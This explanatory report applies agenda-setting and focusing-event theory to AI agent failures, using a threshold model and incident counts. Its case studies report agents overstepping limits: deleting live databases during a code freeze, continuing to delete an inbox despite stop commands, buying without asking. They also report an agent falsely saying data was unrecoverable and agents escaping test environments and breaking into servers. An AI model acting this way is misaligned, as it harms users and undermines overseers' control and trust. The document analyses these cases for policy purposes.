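# Focusing events and AI agent failures: does regulation weaken when everyday mishaps become rarer?

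## How sudden events put problems on the political agenda

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Agents sometimes fail in ways that ordinary users notice, such as deleting the wrong folder or ordering forty of an item instead of four. Each of these everyday mishaps does little damage, but together they give people a reason to want rules on what an agent may do without permission, who pays when it goes wrong and which failures its maker has to report. Would people still press for these rules if agents improved and the mishaps became rare, but a bad failure could do as much damage as before, or more because people hand more work to agents they have come to trust?

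Political scientists who study agenda setting try to explain why governments act on some problems and neglect others, sometimes worse ones, for decades. Much of their answer is that attention is limited. A legislature can debate only a few subjects at a time, and it often picks one just after a sudden, visible harm, which researchers call a focusing event.

John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies, which drew on interviews with people who worked on health care and transportation policy in the United States. He described policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists draft and refine whether or not anyone wants them yet. The politics stream consists of the party balance in government,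 interest groups' preferences and the national mood as elected officials read it. A proposal has its best chance when someone joins all three streams, and Kingdon called the short period in which this is possible a policy window.

The people who connect a problem to a proposal usually have the proposal already written. Thomas Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) gives the USA Patriot Act as a model case. Congress passed it soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but many of its provisions had been on the American right's wish list for years. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2026, when AI agents escaped companies' test environments. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a law and policy think tank, responded by calling for mandatory incident reporting. An event supplies the problem and little else, so a fall in the number of mishaps removes one of the three ingredients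 without changing the proposals or the politicians.

According to Kingdon, officials notice problems through indicators, feedback and focusing events. Indicators are statistics that track a problem over time, such as a crash rate or a count of incidents. Feedback is what officials learn from running and evaluating existing programmes, so a field with few rules produces little of it. Focusing events provide what Kingdon called "a little push", which problems often need because statistics alone do not make them obvious.

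Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, to cover crises and disasters but also symbols that catch on and policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland wants to drop the last two because neither happens at a definite time and place, and most later research has concentrated on disasters anyway. For agent mishaps, though, symbols and personal experience may matter more than crises and disasters. A legislator whose own agent has deleted a week of appointments already knows about the problem firsthand. Kingdon also thought that symbols catch on when they sum up something people already vaguely sense, as the CAT scanner did for the rising cost of high-tech medicine. Many minor annoyances with agents could create that vague sense even if none of them made the news, and it would probably fade if the annoyances stopped.

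### What counts as a focusing event

Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) gives the stricter definition of a focusing event. The event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or reveal possible future harm, and the harm must fall, or be able to fall, on a definable area or community of interest. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at virtually the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) calls Birkland's study the gold standard among students of disaster policy. Birkland is a co-author of *During Disaster*, but his definition is the usual one.

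Suddenness matters because people who had never thought about a subject learn all at once that something is wrong. DeLeo and colleagues add that events have more influence when officials can claim that nobody could have foreseen them, because the blame then shifts from human error to chance.

Because possible harm counts, focusing events include near misses, which cause little or no damage but could easily have caused a great deal. In practice, near misses may have very little effect. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, an essay on AI politics, Anton Leicht rates their salience (the attention they get from the press, the public and policymakers) as extremely low. If an agent tried to order pathogens and the seller grew suspicious at the last moment, the episode would be a good example for a presentation but would make few headlines.

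Kingdon noticed that aviation produces more focusing events than driving, even though flying is safer. The deaths from a plane crash all happen in one place on one day, while deaths from car accidents are spread across the country and over time. Everyday agent mishaps are spread out in the same way, and they are closer to minor car accidents than to fatal ones.

By definition, everyone must learn of a focusing event at once, so insiders get no head start. COVID-19 doesn't meet this part of the definition, because American health officials were working on the virus at least a week before most of the public had heard of it. A failure inside an AI company might not meet it either, because the company learns first and may be the only party that ever learns, unless it publishes what happened or an outside victim notices.

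Birkland speaks of potential focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. AI has already supplied examples of the uncertainty. An August 2026 essay, *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, goes through a series of AI hacking incidents from the preceding nine months that drew little response from American policymakers. Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and letters followed from the leaders of a House subcommittee and from fifteen state attorneys general. (A warning shot, in AI safety writing, is a limited harmful or alarming event that prompts action before a much worse one.)

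The requirement that focusing events be rare complicates the question about agents, because each failure could count for more if there are fewer of them. Birkland suggests, as a hypothesis for later research, that events may stop working as focusing events once they become frequent. For example, the fiftieth database deleted by an agent is unlikely to get as much coverage as the first.

However, there is also evidence that events have more influence when several happen close together. In Kingdon's interviews with transportation experts, every mention of aviation accidents came in 1979, after a midair collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago. Kingdon's explanation was that people can dismiss one accident as a fluke, but two close together look like a trend. DeLeo and colleagues likewise cite research in which policy windows tended to open after accumulated experience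 rather than single events. So if AI agents failed less often, each failure would be more striking but also more isolated. We can't tell from the definition of a focusing event which effect is larger.

### Long calm and abrupt change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied policy over decades and found that in most areas it barely changes for long periods and then changes abruptly, a pattern they named punctuated equilibrium. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, attribute this pattern to limited attention. Small communities of officials, experts and interest groups handle most issues out of public view, thousands of them in parallel, and make marginal adjustments. Where a single interest dominates such a community, it holds a policy monopoly, which depends on a favourable public image of the subject and the indifference of everyone else. Pressure for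 change then tends to fade. If outsiders come to see the subject differently, it can reach Congress and the president, who take up one or a few issues at a time. At that level, small changes can amplify one another. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern and congressional hearings all increased together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

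Such a jump need not have a large cause. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a pile of sand on which grains fall slowly and steadily, causing mostly small slides and a few huge ones. A "mighty blow" can set off a policy change, and so can minor events that add up over years. Cairney (2011), in the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium*, similarly warns against equating these abrupt changes with single events. Everyday agent mishaps could add up in this way and help to change policy, even though hardly any of them would meet Birkland's definition. If so, a world with fewer mishaps would lose that slow build-up as well as the headlines.

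Public attention also fades, in a pattern that Anthony Downs described in 1972 as an issue-attention cycle with five stages: a problem exists but few people notice it; the public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it; people realise what progress would cost; interest gradually declines; and the issue enters a "post-problem" stage. Downs relied on impressions, chiefly of environmental politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, counting every body that the government created, replaced or abolished. Activity came in waves but did not fall back to its old level. In the five policy areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare the two periods, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. They concede that this is a rough measure, because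 a government can reshuffle its offices without changing any policy. The finding still gives a reason to care about when a policy window opens, because if an early run of mishaps led a government to set up an office for agent incidents, the office could well remain after the mishaps became rarer.

### Regulation without a disaster

A government that no longer sees many everyday mishaps can still act before a catastrophe. DeLeo and colleagues argue from the history of epidemics that indicators can rise quickly enough to have the effect of a sudden event. COVID-19 dominated the congressional agenda even though it fits Birkland's definition poorly. It was rare and harmful, but it reached the United States weeks after its discovery in China, it spread worldwide, and officials knew of it before the public did. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that indicators and events lie on a continuum, and they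 sort outbreaks by how fast cases build up and how long the episode lasts.

| | Over in weeks or a couple of months | Lasts many months or longer |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases build up gradually** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little attention from US policymakers | Avian influenza: time to prepare, including changes to vaccine liability law |
| **Cases build up rapidly** | SARS in 2003: a burst of attention that soon fades | COVID-19: several policy windows, one after another |

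Their statistics only partly support the argument. DeLeo and colleagues compared case counts for six outbreaks or groups of outbreaks with mentions in the Congressional Record and the New York Times, quarter by quarter from 1995 to 2020. COVID-19 had by far the largest effect on both. The 2009 swine influenza pandemic, one of their own examples of a fast-rising indicator that worked like a shock, had no statistically significant effect on either. The 2014 Ebola epidemic, another of their examples, had a significant effect on mentions in the newspaper but not in Congress. Avian influenza, which never infected more than 120 people in a year, did have a significant effect in Congress. The speed of the rise is evidently not the only factor. Legislators can also start discussing a problem when a slow count points towards something frightening, and with avian influenza this gave them time to prepare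 before a pandemic arrived.

Such attention does not guarantee preventive rules, however. By the third quarter of 2020, Congress had passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19. They paid for relief, testing and care, and loosened the rules of existing programmes, but DeLeo and colleagues judged that none of them changed policy to prevent the next pandemic.

For agents, the counterpart of a case count would be a count of serious incidents and near misses that rose over a few months. The comparison is imperfect because the World Health Organization publishes figures on outbreaks, and doctors and laboratories have procedures for reporting cases, while a count of agent failures would have to come largely from the companies that build and run the agents. If reporting is voluntary, the count will depend on those companies' willingness to report as well as on how many failures occur.

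### Three claims to keep apart

The worry about rarer mishaps combines three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One possibility is that fewer visible failures lead to less press coverage, less public concern and less demand for regulation and incident reporting. This would be wrong if each remaining failure drew enough extra attention to make up for the missing ones, or if indicators or unrelated complaints about AI kept the subject on the political agenda. Less pressure for regulation would not always be bad. If small and large failures have the same causes, fewer mishaps mean less danger and a weaker case for new rules. Less pressure would be a problem if the causes differ, because everyday mishaps could then become rarer while the risk of something much worse stayed just as high.

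Another claim is that governments wait for one large disaster before they act. Leicht comes closest to making this argument for AI. When safeguards stop casual troublemakers, the small harms that might have served as a tolerable warning disappear. The first harm anyone notices may then come from a determined group with the resources to get around the safeguards and do correspondingly large damage. Leicht is writing about deliberate misuse. The argument applies to accidents only if making agents dependable at ordinary tasks leaves the rare, severe failures in place, which is plausible but needs to be shown. A legislature that acted on near misses, statistics or an event of moderate size would be evidence against the claim that governments wait for a large disaster.

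The remaining claim is that companies become less willing to disclose their failures as failures become rarer. Testing it would require knowing what share of failures companies disclose and how much they tell about each, and outsiders can seldom observe that share. A falling number of published incidents would not be enough, since the number would fall even if companies disclosed every failure. A reporting law could keep disclosure up after public pressure had gone. Without one, a company that doesn't disclose its failures also withholds the figures needed to build an indicator.

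## What rarity does to attention: a threshold model and the evidence against it

Punctuated equilibrium describes a pattern in policy, but not how long a government would take to react to a given run of bad news. To estimate that, we need an account of how officials turn information into decisions, such as the one Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner published in 2005. With a few added assumptions, their account gives a rough answer for AI agents. If mishaps become rare enough, people may forget them as fast as they occur, so the pressure for new rules never builds up. However, there is evidence that people respond to rare events more strongly than this suggests.

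### Why policy lags and then lurches

Officials usually have more information than they can use. Jones and Baumgartner argue in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* that decision makers seldom weigh all the available indicators, and tend to lock on to one and neglect the others. A regulator of AI agents, for example, could draw on customer complaints, insurance claims, press reports, security researchers' findings and the companies' own incident counts. None of these is reliable alone, but the regulator could weight each one, add them up, and tighten or loosen the rules as the total rose or fell. When officials follow one indicator instead, policy drifts away from what the full set would justify, and the errors accumulate until officials can no longer ignore what they left out. They then scramble to catch up and often overcorrect. Jones and Baumgartner call this disproportionate information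 processing.

One of their examples is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. American policymakers had plenty of information about problems in the prison but treated it as irrelevant until photographs came out. The photographs mostly made the problem more salient.

Officials could easily fixate on AI agents' everyday mishaps, because those are the failures that they and their constituents see. A fall in mishaps would then look like a fall in overall danger, even if less visible indicators, such as near misses in companies' own tests, were getting worse.

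Jones and Baumgartner look for disproportionate responses in the whole distribution of policy changes rather than in single decisions. They measure its kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values account for most of the variation in a set of numbers. To calculate it, you average the fourth powers of the numbers' distances from their mean, then divide by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a budget rose by 1% in half of all years and fell by 1% in the other half, its yearly changes would have a kurtosis of 1. If it did not change in 98 years out of 100, rose by 10% in one year and fell by 10% in another, the kurtosis would be 50.

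They then simulated two ways of weighting five indicators. They generated 10,000 random values for each indicator and distorted each set differently, so that none followed a bell curve. When they weighted the indicators equally, the totals had a kurtosis of 2.94, almost exactly that of a bell curve. When they gave one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each, the kurtosis rose to 5.65. So officials who rely mainly on one indicator can produce erratic policy even when the full set of indicators changes smoothly. Actual changes in US federal spending from 1947 to 2003 are far from a bell curve, with many tiny adjustments and a few enormous ones.

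Erratic policy is weaker evidence of poor attention where one kind of event is far larger than all the others. If a handful of very large failures caused most of the harm from AI agents, a government that responded in exact proportion to the harm would also do almost nothing for years and then a great deal at once. An abrupt change in agent policy would therefore not prove that officials had been neglecting the evidence.

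Political institutions also add delay. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, compare them to the plates of the earth's crust, which friction holds in place until pressure builds enough to cause an earthquake. Their example is Social Security, the US public pension system. Between 1939 and 1950, presidents and advisory commissions called for the system to grow, and committees in both houses of Congress held hearings, but Congress made only two very minor adjustments. Then, in 1950, without a disaster to prompt it, Congress raised benefits by 77% and greatly widened coverage. Spending grew by 25% in one fiscal year and 37% in the next.

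Jones and colleagues compared 15 datasets covering hearings, news coverage, statutes, budgets, elections and the stock market. All of them had more small changes and more extreme ones than a bell curve would, and the pattern was stronger in institutions where agreement was harder to reach. Legislators can discuss a problem much more easily than they can pass a law about it. After a moderate AI agent failure, we should therefore expect letters and perhaps a hearing well before any statute, and we shouldn't take the letters as a sign that a statute is coming.

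### A model with an attention threshold

Jones and Baumgartner also built a model in which neglected problems accumulate over time; the political scientist James Stimson suggested the idea and wrote the code. In each period the government receives a signal, S, which stands for how strongly that period's news calls for action. The government's response, R, depends on whether the current signal and the accumulated past signals together exceed a threshold, C:

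- R = βS if S plus the sum of past signals is greater than C
- R = λβS otherwise

C is the attention threshold, the level of accumulated bad news above which a government stops making marginal adjustments and reconsiders its policy. The number β scales every response and is set at 1 from here on. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a response that gets through below the threshold, so the response there is λS. The government does not respond until the total exceeds C if λ is 0, and the threshold makes no difference if λ is 1.

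In the run that Jones and Baumgartner illustrate, C is 3, λ is 0.4 and β is 1. They fed in a million random signals from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so only about one signal in 370 was as large as 3 by itself, in either direction. The signals had a kurtosis of 2.998, and the responses 370.89. The distribution of responses had the same general shape as that of federal budget changes, though the real changes had an even sharper peak and fatter tails. Jones and Baumgartner attribute the difference mainly to positive feedback, which the model omits. Once an issue is moving, attention to it attracts more attention.

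The effect of rarity is easier to see with steady signals than with random ones, which suit a study of budgets. Suppose that agent mishaps do 0.5 units of harm a month, that each unit of harm adds one unit of signal, and that the threshold C is 3. The total reaches 3 after six months and exceeds it in month 7, when the government reconsiders its policy. If mishaps become ten times rarer and do 0.05 units of harm a month, the total doesn't exceed 3 until month 61, more than five years after the start.

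These dates depend on how past signals accumulate. The formula adds them up in full, but Jones and Baumgartner write that only the part of a signal that got no response carries forward. Under that rule, with λ at 0.4, 60% of each signal carries forward and the crossings come in months 10 and 100. The formula also gives no extra response to the backlog at the moment of crossing, although their text describes pent-up pressure. The example therefore shows when a government would reconsider its policy, but not how much it would then do.

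In Jones and Baumgartner's model, accumulated pressure can "blow over" if signals of the opposite sign arrive, but it doesn't fade with time alone. Public attention does fade, as Downs observed, so this section adds a rule for forgetting to their model, under which 90% of the total carries over from each month to the next. Frequent mishaps still take the total across the threshold, but in month 9 instead of month 7. Rare mishaps never do, because their total only climbs towards 0.5, the level at which people forget 0.05 units a month, as much as new mishaps add.

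| How past harm accumulates | Frequent mishaps (0.5 a month) | Rare mishaps (0.05 a month) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it counts | Crosses in month 7 | Crosses in month 61 |
| Only the 60% that got no response counts | Crosses in month 10 | Crosses in month 100 |
| All of it counts, but a tenth of the total fades each month | Crosses in month 9 | Levels off at 0.5 and never crosses |

Only a large event could then make the government reconsider. Of the 0.5 units, 0.45 carry over into the next month, so that month would have to bring more than about 2.55 units of harm, about fifty times the usual amount. This matches the claim that governments wait for one large disaster. In the model, forgetting and a low rate of mishaps are enough to produce this result, without any change in anyone's motives.

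If a tenth of the total fades each month, steady harm of 0.3 units a month or less never pushes it over the threshold. Harm would therefore only have to fall by two-fifths from the original 0.5 units, which is much less than a tenfold drop. But the result is sensitive to the speed of forgetting. At 10% a month, a memory halves in about six and a half months. If halving took longer than about three and a half years, even mishaps ten times rarer would eventually push the total over the threshold.

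Baumgartner (2015), in *Policy Competition and Friction*, thinks a problem could stay below the threshold indefinitely, and warns against assuming that neglect always ends in discovery and correction. His example is air travel, where the airlines are highly organised and the passengers are not. He sees no reason to expect this imbalance to end. He also describes a study of lobbying in which about a fifth of the cases failed without provoking any opposition, because the lobbyists never got their issue onto the agenda. A small problem can therefore be harder to fix than a large one. The users of AI agents resemble the airline passengers. Each loses a little, and few would join a campaign over a wrong purchase, while a handful of companies have a great deal at stake in the rules.

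### What the model leaves out

Rarer mishaps do less harm each month, so a sensible government would respond to them more slowly. If all past harm counts and nobody forgets, the government reconsiders its policy after roughly the same total harm whether mishaps are frequent or rare, but it takes ten times longer when they are rare. Even the problem that never crosses the threshold may not deserve new rules, if 0.05 units a month is all the harm there is. The delay is dangerous only if the risk of a catastrophe stays high while everyday mishaps become rarer, and the model doesn't show whether it does.

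The model also assumes that the signal reaching the government equals the damage an agent does. In practice, a company may not disclose a failure, a newspaper may decide the story is stale, and a user may not regard what happened as a failure at all. How often each of these happens could change as mishaps become rarer.

The further assumption that a larger event always pushes a government harder towards action can fail, according to a theoretical model of climate policy (Galanis, 2026). In the model, a disaster makes people more convinced of the risk, but it also destroys wealth and so makes prevention harder to afford. Moderate disasters may prompt more prevention, while very severe ones can reduce spending on it even as public demand for action rises. The argument would apply to AI agents only if a failure damaged the economy badly enough to strain public budgets, and it is stronger for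 expensive measures than for a duty to report incidents, which costs a government little.

### Whether experience accumulates

Research on floods gives some support to the idea that governments add up past events. In *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, O'Donovan (2017) asked what leads American states to adopt policies for buying out flood-prone land. She built indices of the disasters each state had experienced in the ten years before a policy change, to see whether the rarity of an event mattered less than the accumulation of events. Her exploratory results suggest that the accumulated events of the preceding three years helped trigger policy change.

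O'Donovan is more cautious about this than DeLeo and colleagues, who cite her work. She reports that her findings also support the classic view that a single focusing event can trigger change. Her study is therefore stronger evidence that accumulation matters than that single events do not matter.

If governments also remember agent mishaps for about three years, their memory is longer than the example with forgetting assumes, since a monthly loss of 10% leaves only about 2% of a mishap's weight after three years. Several mishaps a year might then be enough to keep up the pressure. But floods are a poor comparison for a deleted folder, because they are public, return to the same places, and leave state governments with damage to repair. An agent's mishap may leave no trace outside one person's computer, and no state or town has officials who would pass on the memory of it.

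### One dramatic event against many scattered ones

The model adds harms together, so ten deaths in ten towns have the same effect as ten deaths in one place. American state legislators do not treat gun deaths this way. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra counted 856,897 firearm deaths in the United States between 1989 and 2014. More than half were suicides and about 40% were ordinary homicides. Public mass shootings killed 940 people, or 0.1% of the total. The researchers included only single incidents in which at least four people were killed, and excluded shootings connected with gangs, drugs or other crime and attacks on the killer's relatives or partners.

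Poliquin and colleagues assembled more than 20,000 firearm bills and almost 3,200 enacted laws from state legislatures, and compared the year after a mass shooting in a state with other years and other states. A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills introduced by about 15%. Ordinary gun homicides also affected the number of bills, but the researchers estimated that a death in a mass shooting had about 66 times the effect of a death in an ordinary gun homicide.

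Legislatures introduced more gun bills after mass shootings, but those under Republican control loosened gun laws. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*, which summarises the version published in 2020, reports that Republican-controlled legislatures introduced 50% more bills after a mass shooting, compared with 11% more under Democratic control. The Republican-controlled legislatures also enacted 120% more laws that made guns easier to buy, own or carry. The researchers suggest that Republicans were better placed to use the moment because gun rights were part of their party's identity in a way that gun control was not for Democrats.

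The direction of new gun laws later changed. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, campaigners founded Everytown for Gun Safety, and gun-control groups became better organised and funded. The Giffords Law Center counted 42 state laws passed in 2020 that tightened gun controls and 14 that loosened them. Mass shootings had drawn attention to guns throughout, but the laws that followed depended on who had organised and what they had ready to propose.

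For agents, this research suggests that the fear about rarer mishaps may be overdone. If scattered small harms contribute so little per unit of harm, everyday mishaps may never have been what put pressure on legislators, and losing them would make little difference. If, for illustration, harm in a dramatic event counted 66 times as much in the threshold model as the same harm scattered across many mishaps, an event of about 0.04 units would push the rare mishaps over the threshold, compared with 2.55 in the earlier calculation. The mishaps ordinarily do more harm than 0.04 units in a month. A government that responded like this would still wait for a vivid event, but the event could be quite small.

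The figure of 66 should not be used as an estimate for agents. Mass shootings kill people in public, often strangers to the killer, and many people can imagine being there. Few agent failures so far have affected the public as strongly, and a dramatic failure that harms only a company's servers may not do so either. The study also compares concentrated deaths with scattered ones, rather than periods with many mass shootings with periods with few, so it can't show whether an event gains influence because others like it have become rarer. And it measures the effect of mass shootings best for bills, which are easy to introduce, in a field where both sides already had lobbyists and draft laws. Draft rules for AI agents also exist, but a burst of interest in agents might be as likely to produce bills sought by companies that want protection from lawsuits as bills requiring companies to report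 incidents.

### Smaller failures may start to count

The model also assumes that people keep judging mishaps by the same standard as mishaps become rarer. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports evidence that standards can shift. In one experiment, 48 students looked at 800 computer-generated faces, one at a time, and decided whether each person was a threat. The faces ranged from very threatening to not threatening at all. Half of the first 200 faces came from the threatening end. For some of the students, the researchers then gradually reduced that share to 6%. These students began to call faces threatening that they would earlier have judged harmless, while students who kept seeing equal numbers did not.

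The same thing happened with moral judgments. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposals for experiments. The proportion of unethical proposals started at a third for everyone and fell to about 4% for one group. As it fell, that group rejected more of the ambiguous proposals, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. In simpler experiments with blue and purple dots, the shift occurred even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, and offered $10 to the five most consistent people. When blue dots became more common instead, the effect reversed, and people became less likely to call a given dot blue.

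If people judged AI agents in this way, complaints would fall more slowly than mishaps. Once agents had stopped deleting folders, users might start to count a slightly inconvenient flight booking or an email in the wrong tone as a failure. In the model, each remaining mishap would send a stronger signal as the total fell. The reversed result suggests that if mishaps became much more common, people could come to tolerate things they would once have reported.

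Later research shows that the shift depends on whether people learn if they were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the coloured-dot test in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% and analysing the answers of 51 people. Without feedback, people called more of the dots blue, as in the original study. When told after each dot whether they were right, people became stricter and called fewer dots blue. Searches for rare dangers show a similar pattern. In an earlier simulation of airport screening, people missed a considerably higher proportion of the guns and knives when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%.

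Both patterns could appear with agents, in different people. Members of the public who read about agents rarely learn whether a worrying story reflected a real fault, so their definition of a failure could widen. An employee who reviews an agent's actions and learns that each alarm they raised was false could become less likely to raise another. Rarer failures might then lead to more public complaints about trivial faults and fewer internal reports of serious ones.

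The kinds of failure that remain also matter. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor describe 2022 work by Levari that made the rare category more extreme as it became less common. This reduced or eliminated the shift in people's standards, probably because borderline cases look milder beside an extreme one. They also cite studies in which standards shifted for women's body size but not men's, which suggests that existing beliefs influence the effect. If everyday mishaps became rarer while a few agents broke into other companies' computers, the break-ins could make a wrong purchase seem hardly worth mentioning. Standards would then widen least in the situation that the worry about rarity describes, where small failures disappear and severe ones remain.

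A more basic difference is that Levari's students had to judge every face in the laboratory, however rare the threatening ones became, while someone whose agent has worked well for months can stop checking what it does.

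## Are everyday agent mishaps becoming rarer?

The public record does not settle whether everyday agent mishaps are becoming rarer. Agents may well fail less often on a given task than they did in 2025, but people now give them many more tasks. Published counts of AI incidents have mostly risen, though most of these counts come from news reports and so partly reflect what journalists find interesting. People who stop checking their agents also notice fewer failures, even if the agents fail as often as before.

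### Failures, tasks, notice and news

Failures per task can fall while the total number of failures rises, because the total also depends on how many tasks people hand over. Users notice only some failures, and journalists report only some of those. These invented figures show how far the quantities can diverge:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 1 million | 30 million |
| Failures per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
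| **Failures a month** | **1,000** | **3,000** |
| Share that users notice | a half | a fifth |
| **Failures noticed** | **500** | **600** |
| Share of those that reach the press | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 |
| **Press reports** | **10** | **3** |

If the failure rate falls tenfold while use grows thirtyfold, the number of failures triples. Press reports could still fall by 70% because users check less and editors lose interest. If the average failure did as much damage as before, harm would triple while a government that relied on the press would think the problem was shrinking.

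If the growth came from ten times as many people each handing over three times as many tasks, the average user would have 70% fewer failures. Legislators who judged agents by their own experience would feel reassured, even though the total number of failures in the country had risen.

Agent use has clearly grown. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that Muse, Meta's system for agents, quickly reached more than four million users after its release in September. Failure rates are much harder to find. Incident databases don't record how many tasks agents finish without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Even a company that knew its own rate would struggle to compare it across years, because people hand over harder tasks as agents improve.

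### How three mishaps became known

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing in the live system is supposed to change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that the agent then wrongly told Lemkin he could not restore the data, which he recovered himself.

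The public learned of this because Lemkin had been posting about his experiment on social media. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion was unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones, improve its tools for undoing changes, and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. Nolan's account mentions no regulator or legislator.

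Another deletion did get attention in Congress. On April 25, 2026, Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, wrote in a viral post on X that the coding agent Cursor had wiped his company's live database in about nine seconds. The disruption lasted 30 hours, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), and Crane later said the data had been recovered. The Office of Rep. Lieu, a California congressman, posted an opinion piece that evidently refers to this case. It cites an agent's deletion of a software company's entire database in April as an example of mistakes that no human would make.

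Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the agent. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the hosting company Railway let a single command erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Railway could prevent a repeat by requiring confirmation, and Replit's separation of databases is a similar safeguard. Mishaps like these could therefore become rarer without any change in the agents' behaviour. That would support the worry that small failures can disappear while the risk of severe ones remains, because a confirmation step at one hosting company would not stop an agent from breaking into someone else's computers.

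A third case, from February 2026, involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such agent began deleting a user's Gmail inbox in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop. The inbox belonged to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly review of additions to the AI Incident Database. Wang and colleagues also describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. The agent bought a dozen without asking, for about $31.

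The number of mishaps that become public depends partly on who suffers them. An entrepreneur, a company founder, an AI researcher and a journalist all had an audience. Most people who lose a folder to an agent have no audience and may tell only the company's support desk.

Legislators may not need many mishaps, or even a real one, to worry about AI agents. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes Representative Bill Foster, who worried at a June 2026 discussion about whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong because of something an agent has done. He was discussing a hypothetical case. In an August letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked the Speaker of the House for hearings on AI and warned of "a much larger catastrophe", based on breaches during companies' own tests.

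### What the counts show

Editors and volunteers build the AI Incident Database, a public collection, mainly from news reports. It holds 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that totals for past years are provisional because editors keep adding older cases.

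Few of these incidents involve agents. In his review of February to April 2026, Atherton counted 109 new records. Seven were ordinary failures by agents or similar tools, including the PocketOS deletion and the loss of a folder with 15 years of family photographs. He called this an uptick. For May to July, he counted 148 new records and put 11 in a group for agents.

The increase from 7 to 11 cases is misleading because the later group also includes cybersecurity and misuse. The earlier quarter had five such cases in a separate group, so the comparable totals are 12 and 11. At least six of the 11 involved attackers, scammers or people trying to trick an AI system, which leaves at most five ordinary failures, compared with seven in the quarter before.

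These figures are poor evidence that everyday mishaps have peaked. Atherton warns that the groups partly reflect what he chose to research. About fifteen of the 148 records concern Kosovo, for example, because he had gone looking for older cases there. He also left several agent incidents from late July for the next review. The records for May to July include the incident involving Yue's inbox, which happened in February.

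The other large count comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose monitor uses software to find incidents in the news and write entries about them. Help Net Security reports 435 incidents for one month at the start of 2026 and a recent average above 300 a month. But *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) used the same monitor's data and reported a peak of 844 in one month of early 2024. Either incidents roughly halved while the AI Incident Database was growing, or the monitor's counting method changed, so the two figures can't safely be joined into one trend.

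The automatic entries can also be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. The OECD states that such entries do not represent its official views. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's news reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can shrink while the number of incidents in it grows, so that measure cannot show a fall in mishaps either.

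*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed count of agent incidents. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and after merging duplicates had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. In 92 of them nobody had attacked or tricked the system, and 87 of those did real harm. The 92 are the closest thing to a list of everyday mishaps, although they also include failures of driverless vehicles and other machines.

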